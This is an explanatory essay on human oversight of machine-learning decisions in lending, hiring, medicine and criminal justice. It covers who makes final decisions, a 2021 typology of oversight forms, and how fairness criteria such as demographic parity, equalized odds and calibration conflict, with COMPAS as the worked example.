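# Human oversight of machine-learning decisions: how it depends on who decides and how fairness is defined

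## Who makes the final decision, and who oversees it?

Machine-learning software finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to estimate something about a new one. Banks use it to judge loan applicants, employers to sort candidates, hospitals to read scans, and websites to choose which posts stay up. Human oversight means watching such a system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Many laws and company policies call for it, often without specifying who should watch, when, or how closely. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, advises organisations to fit oversight to risk, with formal and robust processes where people have much to lose and lighter ones elsewhere.

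Risk is a sensible place to start, but who makes the final decision and how hard it is to say what a fair outcome would be plausibly matter too. The final decision is the step that settles what happens to the affected person unless someone later reverses it. A typology published in 2021 assigns a form of oversight to each combination of these two factors. Testing it requires defining "decision" and "oversight" carefully, since people use both words loosely.

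### Prediction and decision

Suppose someone asks a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros, and a model puts the risk of default at 12%. That is a prediction. (In machine learning the word covers any unknown fact, including whether a patient has a disease today.) Refusing the loan is a decision, and the 12% does not settle it. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, show why with a little decision theory. Let p be the probability that the applicant repays, α the bank's profit if she does, β its loss if she defaults, and γ what the bank could earn by putting the money to another use. Lending is worth pα − (1 − p)β on average, so a bank that wants the most profit should lend only when

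p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

If the bank earns 1,500 euros on a repaid loan, loses the full 10,000 on a default, and has no other use for the money, it should lend to anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds about 87%. Our applicant, at 88%, gets her loan. If the bank could earn 200 euros elsewhere, the threshold rises to about 88.7% and she does not get the loan, even though neither she nor the model has changed.

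Moving the threshold can also change how fairly the bank treats different groups. Scantamburlo and her co-authors conclude that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, not of the prediction alone. They argue that scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates American defendants' risk of reoffending, create discrimination only when judges act on them. This seems a little too generous to the model's builders, since a score that misjudges one group limits what even a careful judge can do with it. But they do hold the builders responsible for making a sound prediction and for passing on whatever the decision-maker needs to deal with fairness. Different departments or even different companies often handle the prediction and the decision, so a person who checks only the model's accuracy may never see the rule that turns its output into refusals.

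### Three places for the final decision

The bank can handle the same application in three ways. In the first, software compares the 88% with the threshold and sends out the money or a refusal without anyone reading the file. The software then makes the final decision, although people chose the threshold.

Alternatively, the score goes to a loan officer, who decides. Decision support is any arrangement in which a machine advises and a person makes the final decision. In the bank described in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), the officer reads the system's recommendation, considers circumstances such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship, and then approves the recommendation or overrides it with a different decision.

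The bank may also share the decision, either by leaving some applications to the software and others to the officer or by requiring both to agree. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one way of dividing the cases. The machine produces a set of possible answers, which its designers guarantee will contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people and machines together have been more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. For a loan, however, the method would select which applications reach the officer without narrowing her choice, because there are only two possible answers, repayment or default, and any set she received would contain both.

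The name signed on a bank's letter does not show which of these arrangements the bank has. A clerk may approve every recommendation, one every few seconds, because the queue is long and his manager counts files. The machine then makes the decision in practice, even though the clerk is officially the one deciding. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found something similar when it looked at more than 30 employers. They often relied on automated recruitment tools alone, without effective oversight, according to *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the regulator's March 2026 report. Under British law on police data, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018, as amended). The real decision can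 also be made earlier in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cites the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

If the model is good, a careful officer will nearly always agree with it, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that a clerk is accepting recommendations without checking them. The bank can tell the two apart only by looking at what they do when the model is wrong.

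### What oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common definition of oversight, following a 2025 seminar that brought together computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to assign the job to someone and give them training and authority, so a colleague who happens to notice an odd refusal does not count as an overseer.

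The framework has two main parts. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, any people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the overseers, their tools and their own organisation. The overseers watch over the whole task layer, which at a bank would include the loan officer's habits as well as the model.

Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer by what overseers look at and what they can change. In real-time oversight, people stop, alter or override individual outputs before the outputs cause harm. In systemic oversight, they monitor the system over many cases and retrain it, redesign it or change how staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

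In their hiring example, an employer uses software that transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts worse, more so for applicants whose first language is not English, and a bad transcript can lower the score. In case review, a hiring manager checks the sound and the transcription errors for one applicant at a time and can set the score aside. In aggregate monitoring, a technician watches how scores shift between groups of applicants and can switch the software off. Compliance officers judge whether the problems that reach them are really problems of fairness. The manager alone would not be enough, because low scores after noisy recordings look like discrimination rather than bad luck only when someone sees a few hundred of them.

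The template has worked examples for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Completing it for hiring revealed a risk that neither of the two designated overseers would take clear responsibility. This suggests the template is useful for planning oversight, but does not yet show whether using it reduces harm to applicants.

### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the literature instead uses the term "human in the loop". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the term to several earlier uses, in which the human had quite different jobs. In aviation the human prevented unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses helped to train the model. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that developers offer a human in the loop as reassurance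 while hardly anyone examines what the human's oversight amounts to.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the common usage, in which a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors decisions and handles exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is the slowest approach and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring for exceptions is faster but depends on sustained attention, which fades. Reviewing overall performance is workable for large numbers of decisions, but the reviewer notices harm to an individual late.

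Baum and Laux think the image of a loop is misleading, so they define a person's role causally, by asking whether the process would produce a decision without that person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and acts as a gate. If it would, but the person can prevent or change the result, the person is on the loop and acts as a switch. They illustrate the difference with a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the loan officer is away, the refusal therefore waits at level 5 but goes out at level 6 when the time runs out.

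They conclude from this that human oversight belongs to people on the loop. Someone who must click "approve" on every refusal is part of the process, and the click alone does not make that person its overseer. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) adopt the same view in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, writing that a gate people routinely pass "supplies no oversight at all".

One can object that an officer who reads each file properly and blocks the bad recommendations reduces risk as well as anybody could. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, counts review of each output as one form of oversight. It distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Baum and Laux can accept most of this, because they allow one person to hold both roles. But they worry that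 someone who has to keep the process moving will lose the distance needed to criticise it, and where nobody else is available they recommend an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level. The dispute is therefore partly about what the word "oversight" means, and both sides agree that the number of approvals does not show whether anyone examined the cases.

### When oversight happens

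People can check a system before anyone uses it, before a particular decision takes effect, or afterwards. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) call these design time, run time and inspection time. Baum and Laux distinguish three modes for people on the loop, which match these times fairly well.

| Time | Mode | At the bank | What it can change |
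|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Anticipatory | Managers set limits on which applications the software may refuse | All later decisions |
| Before a decision takes effect | Synchronous | An officer stops a refusal before the letter goes out | That decision |
| Afterwards | Asynchronous | A team studies last month's refusals and adjusts the model | Later decisions |

If the bank holds its refusals until Friday and an officer reviews the whole batch before release, Baum and Laux still call the review synchronous, because she can stop each refusal before it affects anyone. Some decisions take effect too quickly for synchronous review. A self-driving car brakes in an emergency faster than any passenger could react, but a person can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. That adjustment counts as anticipatory oversight if people can later review the results and revise the setting; otherwise,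 it is just design.

Tutors who review an AI system's conversations asynchronously may not know whether their feedback has any effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they read anonymised logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, but the team used the feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. The delay is more serious for people affected by a system's decisions. An applicant who was refused a loan last month needs someone to reverse that decision, which improving the model next month will not do. Sterz and colleagues count such reversals as oversight, but the asynchronous mode leaves them out because Baum and Laux aim it at the system's future behaviour.

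The term "reactive" can also be confusing because its meaning varies. Baum and Laux apply it to both synchronous and asynchronous checking, since in each case a person responds to what the system has done. In the 2021 typology, reactive oversight means examining a machine's decisions after it has made them and correcting the system when the results are unfair. In proactive oversight, people set and vet what the machine learns and aims at before its decisions take effect.

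### What an overseer needs

An overseer can be involved at the right point in a decision and still be ineffective. Sterz and colleagues propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

An overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the outcome. She lacks it if her stop button does not work or if an office ignores her objections by default. She also needs epistemic access, knowing enough to recognise a risk and pick the action that would avert it. Someone with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not have it. The third requirement is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. She lacks this, through no fault of her own, if watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, she needs fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees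 a university admissions system and overrides its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, but the applicants would be safer if he could not override the system.

Less dramatic conflicts of intention are probably more common. A personnel manager may have to both invite only the best candidates and correct unfairness. If the only remedy is to invite people who look weaker on paper, these duties conflict. Other pressures, such as exhaustion and automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking), weaken several conditions at once.

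Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility also requires power, knowledge and self-control together. A clerk whose overrides have no effect is therefore not morally responsible for the refusals he signs, even if his job description makes him responsible for them. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

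The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not experiments, and don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough in a given job. They also describe the overseer's situation, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. Meeting the conditions should usually reduce harm, but not always. A loan officer may be alert, well informed, free to override decisions and keen to be fair, and still uphold a hundred refusals that are each defensible but together discriminate, because she sees them one at a time.

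## Which oversight did the 2021 typology assign to which decision?

In September 2021 Mike Teodorescu, Lily Morse, Yazeed Awwad and Gerald Kane set out the typology in *Failures of Fairness in Automation Require a Deeper Understanding of Human-ML Augmentation*, an article for *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, a special issue of the information systems journal MIS Quarterly. They argue that purely technical ways of making a model fair often fail in complex situations, so people have to supplement the machine, which they call "augmentation". *Machine learning systems need informed (i.e., human) oversight*, a 2021 news article from Boston College, where two of them taught, reports that they think every decision process that relies on machine learning needs some augmentation. How much it needs, and at what stage, depends on who makes the decision and how fairness is defined.

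### The two axes

One axis of the typology is who makes the final decision, a machine or a person. The other is the complexity of the fairness criterion, which is a stated test of whether decisions treat people or groups fairly. A criterion is simple if people agree on it and can measure it in advance, and complex otherwise.

| | Simple criterion | Complex criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine makes the final decision** | Reactive oversight (identity checks for loans) | Proactive oversight (filtering posts on social media) |
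| **A person makes the final decision** | Informed reliance (AI-assisted skin examination) | Supervised reliance (scored video interviews) |

The four names come from the 2021 typology, while the examples and what follows about them come from Boston College. The Boston College account uses only the two names in the top row. It calls the skin examination "decision support" and gives the interviews no label, but its descriptions fit the remaining names well enough, since the doctor is told about the software's bias and the recruiter gets a supervisor. "Decision support" is a slightly unfortunate label for just one cell, because the recruiter also gets a machine's advice before deciding.

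### When the machine decides

Some financial technology companies use a model to verify applicants' identities as part of deciding who is worth lending to. Fairness presumably counts as simple here because there is a right answer (the applicant either is or is not the person on the passport) and because the law already forbids lenders to treat applicants worse because of their race or sex. A lender can therefore define a fair result beforehand and measure afterwards how far the model falls short of it.

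Boston College describes reactive oversight as sufficient for such cases, meaning that a person examines the outcome after the model produces it. If the results do not routinely comply with the rules against bias, managers should give developers clearer fairness objectives.

"Routinely" suggests that the manager is looking for a pattern. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 1% of genuine white applicants and 4% of genuine Black ones. A table of the month's rejections would show this difference, which no single file could, provided the lender knew the applicants' race and later found out which were genuine. Correcting the pattern doesn't reverse earlier rejections, so an applicant whom the model has already turned away still needs a way to appeal.

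A social media filter also makes final decisions, but people disagree about what a fair filter would do. Boston College warns that the filter may reflect its developers' opinions and create "ideological echo chambers", and that savvy users may manipulate it by flooding the platform with their own views. Checking afterwards would be a weak defence against either danger, because the checker would have no accepted standard for judging the results and the filter might already have learned from those users' posts.

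The 2021 typology therefore assigns people a larger and earlier role. Under proactive oversight, people manually vet the feedback the model learns from and guide it towards "agreed-upon standards of right and wrong". Managers therefore have to assign staff to the learning process as well as to its results, though nobody has to read every post before it goes up. But content filtering belongs in this cell because people have not agreed on the standards, so someone has to bring about an agreement before the vetters can apply it.

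### When a person decides

In the third example, a family doctor points a phone at an unusual bump on a patient's skin, and an app estimates whether a specialist should look at it. The doctor makes the final decision. If the developers trained the app mostly on white patients, its output may be faulty for Black, Latino or Asian patients. That fault would be serious but easy to describe. Nearly everyone agrees the app should detect disease equally well on any skin, and later tests can show whether it did.

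Here Boston College calls it sufficient to teach the decision-maker how the software may be systematically unfair. Managers arrange the teaching before the doctor relies on the app, and she then allows for the bias at each consultation without anyone checking her decisions. This takes little effort, but it depends heavily on what she is taught. A doctor who hears only that the app is "less reliable on dark skin" does not know whether to refer more of these patients, refer fewer, or ignore the app. She needs to know the direction of the error. If the app misses more disease on dark skin, she should distrust its negative results for these patients.

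The last example is a platform that tracks how job candidates behave in video interviews and assesses their employability. The hiring company makes the final decision. It may recognise that the scores could be skewed but be unable to determine exactly how. For example, the system may have learned from past decisions and so recommend that a company with mostly male staff hire more men. Teaching the recruiter about the bias would not work as it might for the doctor, because nobody knows exactly what the bias is.

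Managers, or even other automated systems, should therefore double-check the recommendations. Of the two arrangements in which a person decides, this one involves more oversight because it adds a second checker to the first. Boston College doesn't specify when the second check should happen. A manager could re-examine each score before the recruiter acts on it, or review a whole season's recommendations together. Reviewing them together seems better suited to catching a bias that nobody can see in one interview.

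### The reasoning behind the axes

The argument seems to be that when a machine decides, no person is present, so people can act only on its input or its output. If they have a clear test of fairness, they can measure the output, but otherwise waiting for it gains them little and they have to work on the input. When a person decides, she is present for every case, so the question is whether she can correct for the machine's bias. Others can tell her what the bias is if they know it, and if they don't, someone else has to look for it.

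Complexity thus calls for more oversight whoever decides, with people involved earlier when the machine decides and additional checkers when a person does. It is not obvious why each kind of oversight should be limited to one kind of decider. If the interview platform would be trained on biased hiring decisions, people could vet those decisions first, which would be proactive oversight of a system that only gives advice. This might do more good than a second opinion on the scores.

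"Complex" also covers two different problems. People disagree about what a fair filter for political posts would be, and no amount of investigation would settle which posts ought to stay up. In the hiring case, they may well agree that equally able men and women should have the same chance of a job, but not know whether the interview software gives it to them. An investigation could find out how the scores were skewed. The company could then teach its recruiters about the bias, and by the typology's own logic the case would move to informed reliance.

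### The 2020 framework

Some of this reasoning goes back to *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the same four people that sets out a single process for any organisation, with hiring as the running example. The paper opens with Amazon's abandoned recruitment program, which learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down applicants whose résumés contained the word "women". Leaving sex out of the data does not prevent this, because the names of women's colleges and clubs still reveal it.

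In the design phase, an organisation lists the protected attributes in its data (characteristics such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination). It then calculates how strongly each one correlates with every other feature, and treats a feature with caution if the correlation exceeds roughly 0.5. It also chooses a fairness criterion before anyone builds the model. Fixing one kind of unfairness can worsen another, so Morse and colleagues supply a decision tree for this choice. In the development phase, developers check that the data represent the population and look for less obvious proxies, such as American zip codes, which can stand in for race.

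The third phase is "post-hoc model assessment", in which the organisation tests the trained model, has people oversee it, and reassesses it periodically as applicants and jobs change. Reactive oversight can involve a lot of work even where fairness is simple, as one of the tests shows. An employer easily discovers that it hired a weak candidate but rarely that it rejected a strong one. Morse and colleagues therefore suggest letting through a few candidates whom the software would have rejected. If the software recommends people who score at least 90 out of 100, the employer could let through a small random sample of those between 80 and 90 to estimate how many good applicants the threshold excludes. A lender has a similar problem with its identity checks, since an honest applicant who fails one may go elsewhere.

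For the human part of oversight, Morse and colleagues propose an independent committee whose members know both machine learning and the field where it is used, such as hiring. The committee checks a sample of résumés and predictions by hand, looks for unfairness to subgroups such as women from racial minorities, and runs a small trial before a wider release. It then monitors how the system changes in use and has it switched off if something looks badly wrong. Morse and colleagues would prefer neutral outsiders, but think that even an internal auditor is useful if the unit that builds the model does not control the auditor.

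"Post-hoc" here means after training, so much of the committee's work comes before the system has decided anything about the wider public. Reactive oversight in the 2021 typology resembles only the later part of that work, together with the return to the design phase when managers give developers clearer objectives. Proactive oversight is more like the design and development phases, with people continuing to vet what the system learns. These similarities suggest that the typology's authors started from one long process, which they had recommended for every system a year earlier, and chose the part that each kind of decision needs most. This makes their advice easier to follow, but a lender that did only what its cell prescribes could skip the trials they had recommended before release.

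### An argument and a research agenda

The 2021 article is a conceptual paper, described as "an issues and opinions commentary" in the notes to an interview with three of its authors (Play Podcasts, 2021). It connects each of the four types to earlier research on information systems and raises questions for others to study. The largest is whether older theories in the field still hold, since they concern software that people wrote as code, while a machine-learning tool gets its behaviour from data.

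The examples illustrate the typology's four categories but do not test whether the prescribed oversight works better than the alternatives. To test the claim about skin examinations, a researcher might give one group of doctors the app alone, a second group the app and a lesson about its bias, and a third group the app, the lesson and a colleague who checks their decisions. If education is sufficient, the second group should miss about as few cases of disease on dark skin as the third. The word "sufficient" comes from a short Boston College piece for general readers, and the authors may hold the view less firmly than it sounds.

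### What the axes leave out

Many organisations divide decisions between machines and people. A lender might let software accept clear matches and send blurred photographs to a clerk, so the decision has no single place on the first axis. Classifying the two streams of applicants separately would overlook the rule that divides them. If the camera works less well on dark skin, more Black applicants will have to wait for the clerk, even if the software and the clerk each treat their own applicants fairly.

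The typology also does not account for stakes. It puts an identity check for a library card in the same cell as one for a mortgage, although a wrongful refusal harms the mortgage applicant far more. The EDPS (2025) instead emphasises the "critical window" before an output takes effect, when an operator can still prevent harm to people's lives or rights. That may be a good reason to stop a doubtful mortgage refusal in advance, even if its fairness would be easy to measure later. The axes do not account for speed or volume either. A decision can be too fast for anyone to check in advance, and a manager who can double-check twelve finalists with some care could hardly do the same for twelve thousand applicants.

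The axes also don't account for the overseer's own errors, though the same researchers had written about two of them in 2020. In ethical fading, a manager loses sight of the moral side of a decision and treats it as a practical matter that the fairness software has already dealt with. In overconfidence, people trust their judgement more than its accuracy justifies. Morse and colleagues give the example of school principals who rely too much on a model that rates teachers, especially after developers have tried to remove its sources of unfairness. This is a problem for the cells with simple criteria, where a reviewer has most reason to believe that the developers have succeeded. The evidence for ethical fading here is indirect, since it comes largely from studies of people who deal with others remotely, who tend to feel less accountable and less empathetic than people who meet face to face.

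The typology also assumes that a system sorts or scores cases, as in all four of its examples, and this assumption has become more restrictive since 2021. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight were meant for a classifier, software that sorts cases into categories and gives the result to a person. It is less clear where in the typology to put a system that carries out a long series of actions, some of them final and some not.

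### Can an organisation settle fairness once?

The typology treats a decision's place in the table as fairly stable. FAIR ("fairness adaptation through AI-augmented responsiveness"), published in MIS Quarterly in 2026, challenges this for systems that automate decisions. It is a design theory, which means it explains a problem and prescribes how to build something that deals with it. According to FAIR, tensions over fairness persist, and organisations cannot resolve them with one-off interventions because the choices involved depend on one another. For example, a lender that loosens its identity check for one group, to equalise wrongful rejections, may let through more impostors who claim to belong to that group. The lender could then tighten the check again or collect better photographs, but either choice would raise new questions about cost, privacy or who has to wait.

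Under the 2020 framework, organisations were already meant to return to earlier phases when the data, their goals or the results changed. FAIR adds that tensions also arise from the system's own design choices, so they would persist even if outside conditions stayed the same. Its remedy is a repeated cycle of finding and resolving tensions in the data, the model and the step from score to decision. AI agents monitor and refine the system, while people set its objectives, decide between competing aims and judge the context. Across an organisation's systems, the balance between human control and machine autonomy depends on the risk of the task, so FAIR takes account of the stakes, which the typology's axes omit.

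If FAIR is right, the lender's identity check needs both forms of oversight that the typology assigns to machines that make decisions. People have to set the aims before the model decides, examine the results afterwards, and then reconsider the aims. But if AI agents do the monitoring, they need oversight too. So does a second automated system that checks the scores from a video interview, because it may have learned from the same past decisions.

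## What makes a fairness criterion simple or complex?

The 2021 typology prescribes different oversight for simple and complex fairness criteria, so its users need to be able to tell the two apart. A criterion can be complex even when its formula is short. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria and can write most of them in a line or two of algebra, but some conflict with each other, and several depend on facts that an organisation cannot observe.

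### Five criteria

Suppose a bank's software decides who gets a loan. Let D = 1 if it grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. Let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would default, and let A be her group, a or b. Then P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability that an applicant from group a gets a loan.

Demographic parity requires the software to grant loans at the same rate in both groups:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).

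A bank can check demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups, without knowing who repaid. Some scholars link a looser version to the "80% rule" in American discrimination law, under which the lower acceptance rate must be at least 80% of the higher one. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity for two reasons. A bank could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. And if the groups repay at different rates, the criterion rules out even software that lends to exactly the people who would repay.

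They propose equalized odds instead, which compares like with like:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b), and

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

Under equalized odds, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, and the same is true among people who would default. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires this only for people who would repay.

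Predictive parity starts from the people who got loans and asks how many of them repay:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b).

Calibration concerns the score, S, before the bank applies a threshold to it. If S is an estimated probability of repayment, it is calibrated by group when, for every value s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s.

A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, 88% of the applicants with a score of 88% repay in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a slightly weaker version, in which people with the same score must be equally likely to have the predicted outcome in both groups, but the score need not be a probability. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration, a decision-maker has a reason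 to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that ordinary training often produces roughly calibrated scores even if nobody has tried to make the model fair.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict is easiest to see with a tool that rates defendants as high or low risk. A "positive" is now someone who reoffends, so a false positive harms the person concerned, whereas in lending it was a loan to someone who defaults. Four quantities describe how the tool performs in a group:

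- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders to whom the tool gives a low-risk rating.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders to whom it gives a high-risk rating.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes p(1 − FNR)N correct high-risk ratings. The other (1 − p)N people do not reoffend, and it wrongly gives FPR × (1 − p)N of them a high-risk rating. Since PPV is the correct share of all high-risk ratings, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones for every correct one. Therefore

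FPR × (1 − p)N = p(1 − FNR)N × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but the base rate p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone high-risk or never rates a reoffender high-risk. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 50% and 20%, with the tool having a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

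| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk ratings | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

In both groups, the tool's high-risk ratings are right four times out of five, and it identifies four out of five reoffenders. Yet people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A as in group B. The tool therefore satisfies predictive parity but not equalized odds. It also fails demographic parity, because it gives a high-risk rating to 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

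Equalizing the two groups' false positive rates would create another problem. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 80% of that group's reoffenders. If it instead had group A's error rates in both groups, it would give 160 correct and 160 wrong high-risk ratings in group B. A judge would then have good reason to take a high-risk rating less seriously for someone from group B.

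Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate, a score cannot meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders do too. Even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal reoffending rates. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a panel of judges would not avoid it.

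### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* brought this conflict to public attention in 2016. ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

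In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the conclusion that the tool was racially biased. The subtitle presented the paper as a demonstration of predictive parity. By ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores were arrested again.

Both sides could be right about the numbers because the base rates differed, at 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. Putting the counts into the identity gives

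Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235.

If COMPAS had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in constructing ProPublica's dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the predictive values but hardly changes the error rates, so ProPublica's favoured criterion is less sensitive to it than Northpointe's.

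Whether the gap in error rates matters depends on what courts do with the scores. Chouldechova imagines a rule that gives people with high-risk ratings longer sentences. If the rule added twelve months, at ProPublica's rates Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not. If a high-risk rating instead brought help with housing or drug treatment, the same gap would give Black defendants more of that help, and few people would object to it for the same reason.

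### Subgroups and values

A system can be fair for one protected attribute and not another. COMPAS scores predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants but not for women and men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

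Combinations of attributes are harder still. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of four groups, and accepts 80 Black men, 80 white women, 40 Black women and 40 white men. It has accepted 60% of each sex and 60% of each race, but Black women were half as likely as Black men to get a loan. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) calls this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts for political advantage, though it need not be deliberate. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making models fair often satisfy a criterion for each attribute separately and still violate it for combinations.

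Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so 5,000 applicants would provide about five people for each. Even a single attribute can be too rare to measure. *Fairness*, another textbook chapter, notes that Sikhs make up less than 0.2% of the American population. A random sample of 5,000 Americans would therefore probably include fewer than ten. An auditor can instead search for the subgroup that the system treats worst. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, but standard machine-learning methods can often do it in practice.

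People may also disagree about what fairness requires even when they have all the figures. *Fairness* uses mortgages to illustrate three views, which lead to different criteria. On the equality view, a bank should offer the same credit to everyone who presents the same risk. On the equity view, it should make somewhat riskier loans to groups that past discrimination has left poorer. The justice view is that the inequality itself should be removed, perhaps through reparations or public housing.

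The method used to satisfy a fairness criterion can be as controversial as the criterion itself. To achieve equalized odds, a bank will generally need different thresholds for different groups, which some people regard as discrimination. Equalized odds may also cost the bank money. In an analysis of American credit scores by Hardt and colleagues, a single threshold for everyone earned the lender more than equalized odds, which earned more than demographic parity.

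### Missing and misleading outcomes

Equal opportunity depends on whether the people a bank turned away would have repaid, which banks rarely know. Suppose a bank accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants and 720 of them repay. It knows its PPV is 90% and can compare that figure between groups. But the share of would-be repayers who got a loan could be anything from 78%, if all 200 refused applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would.

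The bank could narrow this range by lending to a few refused applicants chosen at random. If it lent to 20 of the 200 and 10 repaid, it would estimate that it had missed about 100 good borrowers, which would put the share at 88%. That estimate would still be rough, and the bank would have to make some loans it expected to lose money on.

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. If a school helps every student its software identifies as likely to drop out, and the help works, the software's correct warnings will look like false alarms in the records.

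Even when an organisation observes an outcome, it may not be the outcome it needs to measure. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, but the police make more arrests where they patrol more. If two groups commit crimes equally often and the police arrest one group more, the records will show different base rates. Predictive parity and equalized odds will then appear to conflict, although the groups' equal rates of offending would allow a tool to satisfy both. Labels based on human judgement have a similar problem. A model trained on loan officers' old risk ratings may learn their prejudices and still look accurate when tested against more of their ratings.

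"Default" is also less clear than it sounds. In the credit data in *Classification*, people who were 90 days late on a single account are in the same category as people with much worse records. The chapter suggests that if people cannot agree on an adequate outcome to predict, it may be right to suspend the use of machine learning for that purpose.

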